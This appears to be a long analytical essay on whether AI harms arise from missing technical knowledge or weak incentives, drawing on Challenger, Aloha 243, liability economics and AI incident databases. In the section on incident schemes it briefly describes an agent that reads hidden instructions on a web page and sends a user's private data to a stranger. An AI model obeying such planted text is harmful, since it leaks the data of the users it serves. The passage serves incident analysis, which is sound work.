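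Some readers thought Vaughan was too lenient with the managers. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review by Allinson, accused her of reducing the Challenger launch to the work of administrators following bureaucratic habit. That is unfair to her account of the preceding years, but the objection has more force for the final night, when managers reversed an explicit recommendation not to fly. Documents also show whether a manager followed a procedure more reliably than they show what the manager privately feared.

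### Aloha 243: tests that missed the danger

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, had been swept out of the cabin and died. Downer, a sociologist of technology, considers this an epistemic accident, which happens because a technical belief turns out to be false even though people had good reasons to hold it. He developed the idea in a 2010 working paper and later in an article, *737-Cabriolet*.

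Boeing had designed the 737 so that its skin could tear safely. Metal straps divided the fuselage into panels ten inches square. If a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn, so that the skin would flap open and release the cabin pressure in a controlled way. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around rivet holes, but they believed none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections.

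Boeing had tested these beliefs. It drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section of fuselage to imitate the worst damage it could imagine, damage from a broken engine blade, and the skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the aircraft's planned life, and no major cracks appeared.

Boeing's test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, but the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air. The factory had bonded the aircraft's metal sheets badly, so salt water got between them, corroded the metal and put stress on the rivets. Many tiny cracks grew along a row of rivets and then suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop. In its calculations, Boeing had treated the number of flights as the main factor in fatigue, so its test left out age, salt and bad glue.

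Downer argues more broadly that no test can include everything. Engineers must choose which features of the world to reproduce, and they base that choice on the same theory they are testing. He expected epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative designs, which go beyond existing experience. Unlike normal accidents, epistemic accidents are likely to happen again until somebody finds the false belief behind them, and engineers learn a great deal from them. In 1954, metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, and the wreck sank before investigators could find the cause. A second Comet crashed for the same reason four months later. The Aloha aircraft landed, so investigators could examine it, and engineers changed their methods.

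The official investigator, the NTSB, which later examined the Uber and Tesla crashes, emphasized maintenance instead. It determined that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance program to detect "significant disbonding and fatigue damage." The Flight Safety Foundation reported that contributing factors included management's failure to supervise its maintenance staff properly and the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to evaluate the maintenance program properly. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reported that the vote was 4–1 and that the board also found laxity at Boeing.

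Downer addressed this in a footnote, where he wrote that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, that real maintenance always looks messier than its official description, and that Aloha insisted it had complied with every federal requirement. He also thought it telling that the airline faced few or no sanctions. These are reasons to read the verdict cautiously, but they don't show that competent inspectors would have missed the damage.

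The two accounts are compatible, because two safeguards failed. Poor maintenance can explain why an aircraft with loose, cracked skin was still flying, and the false belief about cracks explains why the skin tore off instead of flapping open. Either better inspection or a correct theory of fatigue could have prevented Lansing's death. The safeguards were also connected, because airlines decide how often and how closely to inspect their aircraft based on how fast engineers think cracks can grow.

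Downer conceded that readers might reject his account of Aloha, and said he used the case to illustrate his argument, not prove it. He reasoned that epistemic accidents must exist if even the best technical knowledge is uncertain. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are. Downer thought that many avoidable failures, and perhaps most, result from organizational errors. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he treated the January 2024 panel blowout on a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as a simple and preventable manufacturing or maintenance error. He also foresaw that companies might use his idea to escape blame, and offered no straightforward way to tell a blameless accident from a culpable one.

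### Applying this history to AI

If Vaughan is right, the Challenger accident fits Casper's claim about best practice poorly, because the engineers followed the procedures of an agency with an elaborate review system. The Aloha accident also fits it poorly, since Boeing's fatigue tests met the government's certification requirements. Casper could reply that best practice would have meant charting the temperatures for Challenger and testing an old, corroded fuselage for Aloha. But people can nearly always think of a better practice after an accident, so this reply makes his claim harder to refute and less informative.

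The Aloha accident also weakens Korzekwa's contrast between AI and ordinary products, because Boeing tested a conventional product carefully and still missed the problem that led to the accident. The contrast still holds in one respect, since an aluminum panel cannot adapt to a test the way Korzekwa's digital organisms did.

Raji and Dobbe's conclusion that investigators rarely blame a technical malfunction looks weaker if Downer is right about how American accident reports assign blame. Part of the pattern would then come from how investigators write, and would appear even where missing knowledge was an important cause. Downer's argument does less to weaken the specific findings against Uber's managers.

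## What evidence could separate the two explanations?

Vaughan and the presidential commission studied the same shuttle launch and disagreed about whether managers had knowingly put the schedule before safety. Disputes about AI are just as hard to settle when people mean different things by "the company could have prevented this harm." A small economic model makes that phrase more precise.

### When a deployer adopts a safeguard

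Suppose a safeguard costs c and prevents an expected harm of H. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 is an expected harm of $10. The deployer bears a share s of the harm through damages, fines, lost customers or a worse reputation, and other people bear the rest. A deployer that looks only at its own costs will adopt the safeguard if c is at most sH. For society as a whole, the safeguard is worth having if c is at most H. When s is less than 1, these two limits create three regions:

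- If c is at most sH, the deployer adopts the safeguard and prevents the harm.
- If c is above sH but no higher than H, the harm is incentive-limited. The safeguard would save more than it costs, but too much of the saving would go to other people.
- If c is above H, the harm is knowledge-limited. Nobody knows a way to prevent it that costs less than the harm itself.

Here c is the cost of the cheapest working safeguard that anyone knows of.

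If H is $10 million, s is 0.2 and c is $6 million, the deployer stands to lose $2 million and would have to spend $6 million, so it does nothing. A law that raised s to 0.7 would change its decision, because it would then stand to lose $7 million. An invention that cut c to $1.5 million would also change it, because that is less than the $2 million the deployer already stood to lose. It is therefore true both that the harm happened because liability was too weak and that it happened because nobody had found a cheaper method.

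In other cases only one remedy works, or neither works alone. If c is 15, even a deployer that bears the whole harm will refuse to spend 15 to prevent a loss of 10. Research that cut the cost to 8 would not be enough either, because the deployer would still lose only 2 from the harm. The harm would then be incentive-limited, and preventing it would also require raising s to at least 0.8.

The term "knowledge-limited" can be slightly misleading. A safeguard may be expensive because nobody has found a better one, or because no better one is possible. For example, having a person check every answer a chatbot gives will always take a lot of time.

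The model also assumes that a deployer acts in its own interest, which is hard to reconcile with the Challenger launch. Charting temperature against booster damage would have taken almost no effort, and NASA stood to lose a shuttle and its crew. Under the model, somebody should have made the chart. When an organization overlooks an easy safeguard that would have benefited it, the harm is neither incentive-limited nor knowledge-limited.

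### Why deployers bear only part of the harm

Economists use a more general version of this model to study accident law. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, supposes that an injurer spends x on care and that the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the total expected cost is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this total. An injurer who always pays for the full harm faces the same total, so he chooses the best level, spending until the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. One who pays only a share s of the harm minimizes x + s·p(x)h and stops sooner. If s = 0.2, he stops when another dollar of care would still prevent almost five dollars of expected harm.

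Injurers often pay for less than the full harm they cause because victims cannot tell who hurt them. Shavell calculates that if victims collect damages in only a fraction q of cases, courts would have to raise the damages from the harm h to h/q to restore the incentive for safety. Suppose only one in fifty of the passengers misled by Air Canada's chatbot would have gone to a tribunal. The damages awarded to Moffatt, a passenger who did, would then have had to be about C$32,500 instead of C$650.88.

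Victims also don't sue when a lawsuit would cost more than they lost, so the injurer has no reason to prevent the harm. In Shavell's example, this is true even when a precaution would certainly prevent the harm and costs only a hundredth as much. Because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, a small startup also has too little reason to worry about harms larger than its assets.

Customers can sometimes give companies an incentive to make products safe when courts do not. Shavell notes that if customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a dangerous one, and its maker would take proper care even without liability. This does not protect people who never bought the product, such as a woman whose face appears in a sexual image made without her consent. Bengio and colleagues cite such images as an example of a market failure, and add that companies have less incentive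 to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that current rules divide liability badly when the developer and deployer are separate companies. Product liability rarely reaches the developer of a defective model, and a contract between developer and deployer does not protect the person who gets hurt. An employee who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

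In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzes what may happen when one developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Only the agencies pay for accidents. The developer gains from safer training only through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. If the agencies pay by subscription, the developer's share of the gain equals its bargaining power, which therefore works much like s.

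The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. But stronger competition can reduce total spending on safety by cutting the profits that pay for it. These results are purely theoretical, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. They give reason to doubt that competition always reduces s, but they don't measure s for any real company.

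### The Hand formula in negligence law

American negligence law contains a similar comparison. In January 1944, the barge Anna C broke loose from a pier in New York, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. He reasoned that an owner is liable if the burden of adequate precautions is less than the probability that the barge will break away multiplied by the size of the resulting injury.

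B in Hand's formula is c in the model, and PL is H if the precaution removes the whole risk. The formula therefore separates incentive-limited harms from knowledge-limited ones. A deployer that causes an incentive-limited harm is negligent by this standard, even though leaving out the safeguard was profitable. If every victim sued and courts applied the formula without error, the incentive-limited region would be empty, because taking care would cost deployers less than paying damages. Shavell points out that under these ideal conditions courts would never find anyone negligent. In practice they do, partly because courts make mistakes, people misjudge how much care is best, companies cannot fully control their employees and some injurers cannot pay.

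*Operational Agency* (2026) applies Hand's formula to AI, counting content filters and human oversight among the precautions in B. It connects the formula to a test American courts use for defective products, which is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. It also proposes that an AI system's internal risk assessments could provide the figures for P and L. This seems optimistic, given the unsolved problems with confidence indicators.

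### Keeping a product off the market

After a harm, critics often say that the company could have withheld the product. In the model, withholding a release counts as a safeguard, and its cost is the value that people forgo by not having the product. The cost of preventing a product's harms, c, therefore never has to exceed the product's value.

An app that undresses people in photographs has little legitimate value, so society would lose almost nothing if it were kept off the market, and the harm it does is incentive-limited. By contrast, withholding a chatbot that helps millions of people and sometimes gets an air fare wrong would probably do far more harm than its errors do. Delaying the chatbot for a month is an intermediate option. People would lose only a month of its benefits, which may be worthwhile if the extra testing prevents a serious harm.

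However, delaying a release can cost the company more than it costs society. Bengio and colleagues observed that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose a delay would prevent a harm of 10 and cost users 2, but would also cost the developer 8 in profits that go to a rival. For society, the 8 is mostly a transfer from one company to another, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. A developer with s as high as 0.7 would still refuse, because it would lose 8 to avoid losing 7. The simple model leaves this out because a safeguard in it has the same cost for the deployer and society.

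Negligence law is also poorly suited to decisions about whether to release a product at all. Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do something from how often they do it. Courts mostly judge how careful they were. Someone who always drives carefully doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so he has no reason to drive less, even if some trips are worth less to him than the risk they impose on others. Similarly, a company that has taken every reasonable precaution with a chatbot may escape liability for the remaining errors, so it has no reason to consider whether the product was worth releasing. Strict liability would force it to consider this, because injurers must pay whether or not they were careful.

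### Why shares of blame need not sum to 100 percent

The harm with c = 6 had two causes, and removing either would have prevented it. Harms like this make it hard to say how much each explanation accounts for. The table below shows how many of 100 invented harms each change would prevent.

| Harms | New knowledge alone | New incentives alone | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 preventable only by new knowledge | 30 | 0 | 30 |
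| 35 preventable only by new incentives | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 25 preventable by either | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 preventable only by both together | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total: 100** | **55** | **60** | **100** |

Of these 100 harms, new knowledge alone would prevent 55 and new incentives alone would prevent 60. These figures overlap because 25 of the harms would be prevented by either change, while 10 would not be prevented by either one alone. Either change alone would therefore prevent most of the harms.

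Sorting the harms by the model's regions does give shares that sum to 100. If new incentives can raise s to 1, 60 of the harms are incentive-limited and 40 are knowledge-limited. But this puts all 25 harms that either change would prevent on the institutional side, because the model's first test is whether a worthwhile safeguard already exists. If the first test were whether new knowledge would have been enough, 55 harms would go to the technical side and 45 would be left over. Since the order of the tests determines which side gets the majority, reporting the four groups separately is more informative. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes a comparable technique from epidemiology, which assigns weights to whole combinations of causes instead of single causes, and these weights sum to exactly 100 percent.

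The biologist Richard Lewontin explained why it is often impossible to say how much each cause contributed to a single event. Lewontin (2006, reprinted from 1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, says people confuse deciding which of two alternative causes produced a result, which is sometimes possible, with dividing a result among causes that interacted to produce it. If two men lay bricks for a wall, one can count how many each man laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, but his argument also applies to a harm that happened because a safeguard was expensive and the deployer had little to lose.

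The ten harms that need both changes create a different problem. Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the standard difficulty with this test, in which two hunters independently shoot and kill the same person at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither seems to count as a cause. By the same test, neither missing knowledge nor weak incentives would count as a cause of the ten harms.

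In public health, the attributable fraction of a disease is the proportion that would disappear if the extra risk from some factor disappeared. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that these fractions usually sum to more than 100 percent, because the same heart attack can be attributable to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Defining a factor broadly also inflates its fraction. One could attribute all breast cancer to being over 15 without learning anything about its causes. Similarly, if "weak incentives" includes every company's wish to make a profit, then attributing nearly all commercial AI harms to weak incentives explains very little.

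Levine solves this by specifying an intervention. Nobody can say how many deaths would follow from "eliminating obesity" without knowing whether the method is diet, surgery or something else. Likewise, the totals of 55 and 60 are meaningful only for a particular discovery and a particular change in the law. If "new knowledge" is left unspecified, it could include a free and perfect safeguard that prevents every harm, so it could be used to explain any number of harms.

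### Why people single out one cause

In ordinary speech, people still talk about the cause of a harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied how people choose it. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, draws two main principles from their work: people single out whatever was abnormal in the situation, and free and deliberate human acts. A fire needs oxygen, but people will usually name a short circuit or a dropped cigarette as its cause. In a laboratory that normally excludes oxygen, they may well name the oxygen. Summers argues that psychology experiments support both principles.

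What seems abnormal depends on the observer. In *Causation Outside the Law*, Lipton (1992) discusses Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India. A peasant may say that drought caused it, while an international food agency may blame the government for not building up reserves. AI engineers and lawyers can disagree in the same way, even if they agree on every fact of the case. An engineer who takes commercial pressure for granted will notice the missing technique, while a lawyer who takes software errors for granted will notice that the company released the product without enough checks.

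The preference for deliberate acts matters when someone misuses a system. If a man uses an image generator to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, most people will name him as the cause and pay less attention to the developer. Hart and Honoré made an exception for opportunities that people commonly exploit. In Lipton's illustration, someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York has helped cause its theft. A developer that knows people commonly misuse its image generator in this way is in much the same position.

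Lipton did not think abnormality could fully explain these choices, because the drought and the lack of reserves would both help explain the famine even if both were normal. He distinguished a cause from a background condition mainly by whether it made the result more likely. This is also a better question to ask about AI, because the answer doesn't depend on what an observer is used to. Five tests can help answer it, though each can give a misleading result.

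### What people knew beforehand

The most direct test is to find out what people knew before the harm happened. An investigator can search emails, test results, complaints and published research for evidence that anyone knew of the danger and of a remedy. If weak incentives explain the harm, we would expect to find that someone knew of both, and that the deployer rejected the remedy or never paid for it. If missing knowledge explains it, we would expect to find that the danger surprised competent people, or that they knew of it but had found no remedy at an acceptable cost. Knowledge of the danger alone proves little because it fits either explanation. For example, the whole industry knows that language models invent facts, but this doesn't show whether a remedy was available.

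The main confound is hindsight. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a city should pay for precautions against flood damage to a riverside property. Some judged before any flood, as if at an administrative hearing, and others after one, as if at a trial. According to Temple Law School's *WHEN A JURY EASILY PREDICTS THE PAST* (2023), 24 percent of the first group thought the city should hire staff for the coming winter to guard against the danger. In the second group, 56.9 percent thought it should have done so, even though some of them had received instructions meant to counteract hindsight.

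Investigators of an AI harm already know that it happened, so they will tend to find that the company should have foreseen it. Relying on documents from before the harm only partly corrects for this, because a company that receives thousands of warnings a year will probably have received one about almost anything that goes wrong. To judge whether the company should have acted on that warning, investigators also need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by harm. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigations. Investigators also need an estimate of the remedy's cost from that time, because a method that is cheap now may have been expensive then.

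### Differences between developers at one date

Developers that release similar products at about the same time can use the same published research. If one product hurts people far less often than another, that suggests a safer product was possible at the time. If the institutional explanation is right, these differences should be large and follow differences in the developers' incentives for safety. For instance, a company that sells to hospitals should cause less harm than one that earns its money from users' attention. If the technical explanation is right, competing products should fail at similar rates, or the differences should follow the developers' skill and resources.

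The main confound is that companies also differ in what they know. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) gave free advice on modern management practices to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. The practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, and the researchers concluded that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not already adopted these profitable practices. A developer with a bad record may also lack knowledge rather than be indifferent. This is less likely for the leading AI companies, whose researchers read the same papers, although companies keep some of their methods secret.

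Comparisons between developers can also make incentives look less important than they are. Lewontin showed that the share of variation attributed to a cause depends on how much that cause varies in the group studied. If all developers face the same weak liability, liability cannot explain why some are safer than others, even if stronger liability would make all of them much safer. Comparisons must also account for how many users each product has and what they do with it. A popular chatbot can appear in more complaints than an obscure one even if it is safer.

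### Changing the pressure or the method

A comparison over time can be more informative if either the incentives or the available methods change while the other stays fixed. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2015) deliberately made such a change in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. They gave some soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a new die, a metal tool that cut more pieces from each sheet of artificial leather. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), puts the saving at 1 percentage point of production costs, in an industry where profit margins average 8 points. After 15 months, few firms were using the die. Cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, and the new die slowed them down slightly, so they feared losing money.

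The researchers then offered one cutter and one printer at some of these firms about a month's earnings for showing that they could use the die. Most of the firms that received the offer and had not yet adopted the die then did so. None of the firms without the offer adopted it in the next six months, and only one did within a year. The sample was small, but it clearly shows that the new method spread little under the old incentives and much more after a modest change to them.

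The die would have made money for the owners all along, so the obstacle was inside the firm, not liability to outsiders. The Indian textile firms had also neglected profitable methods, but mainly because they lacked information. An unused method is therefore not enough to show that weak incentives are to blame.

The pressure on AI developers sometimes changes suddenly after a lawsuit, a new law or a scandal. These changes can partly stand in for an experiment that assigns liability laws at random, which nobody is likely to run. In the worked example, such a change corresponds to raising s from 0.2 to 0.7 while c stays at 6. If harm falls within weeks, too soon for much new research, the developer probably already had the means to reduce it, as we would expect if the institutional explanation is right. If the technical explanation is right, the same pressure should do little to improve the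 product, though the developer might withdraw it. A withdrawal is harder to interpret, because users may lose more from it than they did from the harm.

The main confound is that methods may not have stayed fixed. A scandal can prompt a company to put fifty engineers on a problem, and they may find a new method within a month. Harm can also appear to fall because journalists lose interest or the company makes it harder to complain.

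The opposite test is to introduce a new method while the pressure stays the same, as when c falls from 6 to 1.5 with s at 0.2. If missing knowledge was the obstacle, developers should adopt the method fairly quickly without any new law, and harm should fall. If weak incentives were the obstacle, developers should leave the method unused or adopt it only when customers or regulators demand it. A method that reduces the cost only from 6 to 3 would also remain unused, so a small advance that fails to spread doesn't show that a larger one would fail too.

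The main confound here is that a safety method may also improve the product, as links to sources do for chatbots. If the method brings in enough revenue to cover its cost, even a developer that cares nothing about safety will adopt it. Quick adoption of such a method shows that it was profitable, but not that developers would pay for safety.

Together, the two tests can in principle sort harms into the four groups in the table. If a harm falls after a change in pressure and would also have fallen after a new method, it belongs to the group that either change can prevent. But people rarely observe the same harm under each change separately, and someone who has seen only one change may credit it with the whole improvement.

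### Harms that the developer pays for

Some harms, such as the invented policy that lost Anysphere some subscribers, hurt the developer as well as users. As s approaches 1, sH approaches H and the incentive-limited region shrinks almost to nothing. If the technical explanation is right, these harms should persist despite serious efforts to stop them, much as harms to outsiders do. If the institutional explanation is right, developers should have largely eliminated the harms whose losses they bear, and most of the remaining harm should fall on people who can't make developers bear the losses.

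The main confound is that the trait causing the harm may also earn money. A chatbot that answers every question confidently may lose some customers through its errors but attract many more who would find a cautious chatbot annoying. The developer's losses are then easy to see, but its overall incentive to fix the problem is weak. One way to check is to look at tools a developer builds for its own staff. It has no customers to impress there and bears nearly all the losses from mistakes, so errors that persist in those tools are better evidence that nobody knows how to prevent them cheaply.

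## What do databases of AI incidents show about causes?

Several organizations collect reports of harm from AI. Counting the causes in their records might show which explanation covers more cases. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, had recorded more than 1,200 harms and near misses by October 2025. Its editors work mostly from news reports.

### Six mechanisms of harm

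The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published Hoffmann's study of the database in October 2025. She drew on more than 200 incidents that CSET had examined in detail, following each one from the deployment of the system to the injury, and found six recurring mechanisms. Three of them involve someone who means to do harm:

- **Harm by design:** a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as undressing people in photographs.
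- **Misuse:** a user turns an ordinary system to harm, as when people on the forum 4chan used a voice generator to imitate celebrities saying hateful things.
- **Attack:** someone exploits a weakness in a system, often to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

The other three do not:

- **AI failure:** the system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or gives biased results.
- **Failure of human oversight:** the people supervising the system don't notice or overrule its mistakes.
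- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended but damages the setting it enters. Starbucks' scheduling software matched staff to expected customers, for example, and left workers with shifts that kept changing at short notice.

CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore applied the six mechanisms to a random sample of 200 incidents. She linked 89 to AI failure, far more than to any other mechanism. In 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or used one built to do harm. Several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, so the counts do not add up to 200.

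The uncertainty about those 48, almost a quarter of the sample, matters because missing knowledge can help explain misuse but not harm by design.

Hoffmann also concluded that the risk of harm depends only weakly on how capable a model is, since many of her examples involve simple systems with a single purpose. This counts against the strong technical-knowledge explanation, because engineers generally know more about testing simple software than about testing a large language model. But she inferred it from examples and did not compare how often simple and advanced systems cause harm for the same amount of use.

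### What counts as an AI failure

The 89 incidents are not clear support for the technical explanation, because "AI failure" describes what a system did and not why anyone was relying on it. Hoffmann commented that the figure suggests people continue to deploy AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve. That comment fits both explanations, since research may help a system do a job it cannot yet do, but somebody also decided to use the system for that job.

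Hoffmann left open whether safety practices don't work well enough or companies don't apply them enough, and her data can't be used to decide between these explanations. Doing so would require figures for the cost of a safeguard and the deployer's likely losses, and a news story about a false facial recognition match seldom includes either.

Labels for human error have the same problem. The testing organization ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had paid someone else to take their English test. Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before ETS could invalidate a result, yet reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government canceled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann classed this as a failure of oversight and thought the reviewers had probably trusted the software too much.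 According to her, nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. But adding up the flags would have shown that something was wrong, and that required no research.

### What each coding scheme records

Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tried to code causes in more detail with the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, proposed in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. An annotator first records what the system was for, which news reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, together with expert knowledge, to infer what technology the system used and what technical fault caused the harm. Each label is marked "known" if the annotator is nearly certain of it, even without confirmation from the developer, and "potential" otherwise. In the first 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were potential. Because annotators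 rely on earlier labels, a wrong guess could also spread to later incidents.

GMF records only technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that safe design also depends on how organizations work, and planned to add other perspectives. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page still has fields only for goals, technologies and technical failures. The most common known failure is generalization failure, with 68 incidents, which roughly means that a system did badly in situations unlike those it had learned from. "Unsafe exposure or access" is second with 47, and "lack of transparency" is third with 42. These two sound more like a company's product choices, but they are classified in GMF as technical failures.

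The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks, records whether a human, an AI system or something else caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the taxonomy's creators meant it for classifying risks and that others later applied it to incidents. Its categories are too coarse to separate harms caused by missing technical knowledge from those caused by weak incentives. For example, "unintentional" covers both harm that no one could have foreseen and harm from a fault that managers ignored for years.

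Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a third scheme in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, for systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by sending email. Investigators using it look for three kinds of factor in the same incident. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer's failure to filter the agent's inputs is a system factor, the malicious page is a contextual factor, and the agent's treating the page's text as a command is what they call a cognitive error. This is an improvement because it shows several places where someone could have prevented the harm. The scheme is based partly on an aviation method with four levels, the highest of which is organizational influences, but it has no separate level for these. An investigator could easily record a missing filter, but would have no obvious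 place to record that a manager had dropped it to meet a deadline.

The result can also depend on how far back a coder looks for causes. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by the technical or human problem that contributed most directly to the harm. They traced most incidents to how people used the systems, whereas Hoffmann found that AI failure was the leading mechanism. The results differ partly because Li and colleagues included only systems that generate text, images, audio or video, which are useful for fraud and fake pornography. But coding the most direct cause also tends to leave out earlier decisions by the developer. Turner's doubts about the importance of the last error before a disaster apply here too.

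### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

One of Hoffmann's examples shows how much depends on the classification scheme. Arkansas pays for carers to help people with disabilities at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. The state then switched to an algorithm that used the answers to more than 280 questions to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

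According to *ARChoices*, a guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who represented the beneficiaries, a state review in May 2016 found that 47 percent of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Those who sued alleged an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, which summarizes the state supreme court's ruling in their favor. The Markup (2020) reported that, during the litigation, advocates discovered the software vendor had inadvertently failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. According to Hoffmann, the calculations were wrong for more than 19 percent of beneficiaries. Despite continuing complaints, neither the vendor nor the state found the error until the lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

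The GMF classification listed the goal as allocating care, the method as fixed rules ("conditional logic") and the likely failure as "incomplete data attribute capture," because the calculation left out relevant facts about people's health. That coding suggests that the software needed fixing. Under the MIT taxonomy, the AI Incident Database listed the cause as AI, the intent as unintentional and the timing as after deployment. It described the risk as a "lack of capability or robustness," which makes the case look like a limit of the technology.

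Even one scheme can produce different labels. A second record in the AI Incident Database, which names an Arkansas beneficiary among the victims, lists the intent as intentional. By December 2026, an automated classifier had also changed the database's main label for the first record to "loss of human agency and autonomy," with lack of capability as an additional label. The record shows no new information about Arkansas in the meantime.

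Neither scheme can record what the lawsuits revealed about the state agency. Legal Aid of Arkansas reported that the agency admitted losing the data it had based the hours on. The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of no one at the agency who could. The founder of the classification system worked out one client's result for a federal trial, and his result differed from the software's. Legal Aid was a party to the dispute, but most of this evidence is admissions and testimony from the other side.

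Federal rules pushed the state in the same direction. The Arkansas Department of Human Services said the federal government had approved the program on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours. A federal official later told the state, in an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that it could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion.

This evidence favors the institutional explanation. Checking the software by hand on a few dozen patients with common conditions would probably have exposed the error without any new science. People who depended on the program also had little power to hold the agency accountable for mistakes until they found a lawyer. But the evidence doesn't show that officials considered such a check and rejected it. They may have overlooked it, much as NASA's engineers never charted temperature against damage.

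The software error also accounts for only some of the harm. If the 47 percent and the 19 percent refer to the same group of people, at least a quarter of all beneficiaries lost hours even though the software had not miscalculated their cases. Some of those cuts may have been reasonable. Others may have left people without care they needed because the agency had set the hours too low, and someone classifying the incident by looking for a malfunction will miss those cases.

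### Harms and records that are missing

Most incidents never lead to a trial, so outsiders see the wrong output but not the decisions behind it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. Annotators using GMF attributed the insults to "distributional bias," but better records might show that the developer gave poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. The public databases have no logs of what a system did and little information about how its developer built it. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need an organization's own records, such as its documented safeguards and who approved changes to them. Laws now require reports to authorities, but mainly for the most serious incidents.

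These gaps probably make missing knowledge look more important than it is, because outsiders can see an error but usually can't tell whether a safeguard was neglected. Lawsuits may have the opposite effect in the few cases that reach court, since the victims' lawyers look for neglect.

News coverage also determines which harms enter the database. Hoffmann warned that the database overrepresents attention-grabbing incidents and probably underrepresents integration harm. Editors' interests affect the selection too. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports about fake election videos in Kosovo led him to search the local press for earlier ones. About 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which reflects his search more than any special danger there.

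AI incident databases rarely include slow harms, such as students learning less because they lean on AI. Li and colleagues noted that both archives they used define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. Leaving out slow harms could bias a count against the institutional explanation, because these harms are hard to trace to any company, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. But they are also hard to measure, so developers may not know how to prevent them.

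### What the counts can show

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In 2026 the editors added 148 records from May through July and, judging by the numbering, another 109 from February through April. These 2026 counts go by the date a record was added, so they can include older incidents, such as an arrest in June 2021. Totals for past years also change as editors add older cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

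The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that collects news stories automatically, and its figures are much higher. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* puts its count at 435 for a single month at the start of 2026. By early December the OECD had listed a total of about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

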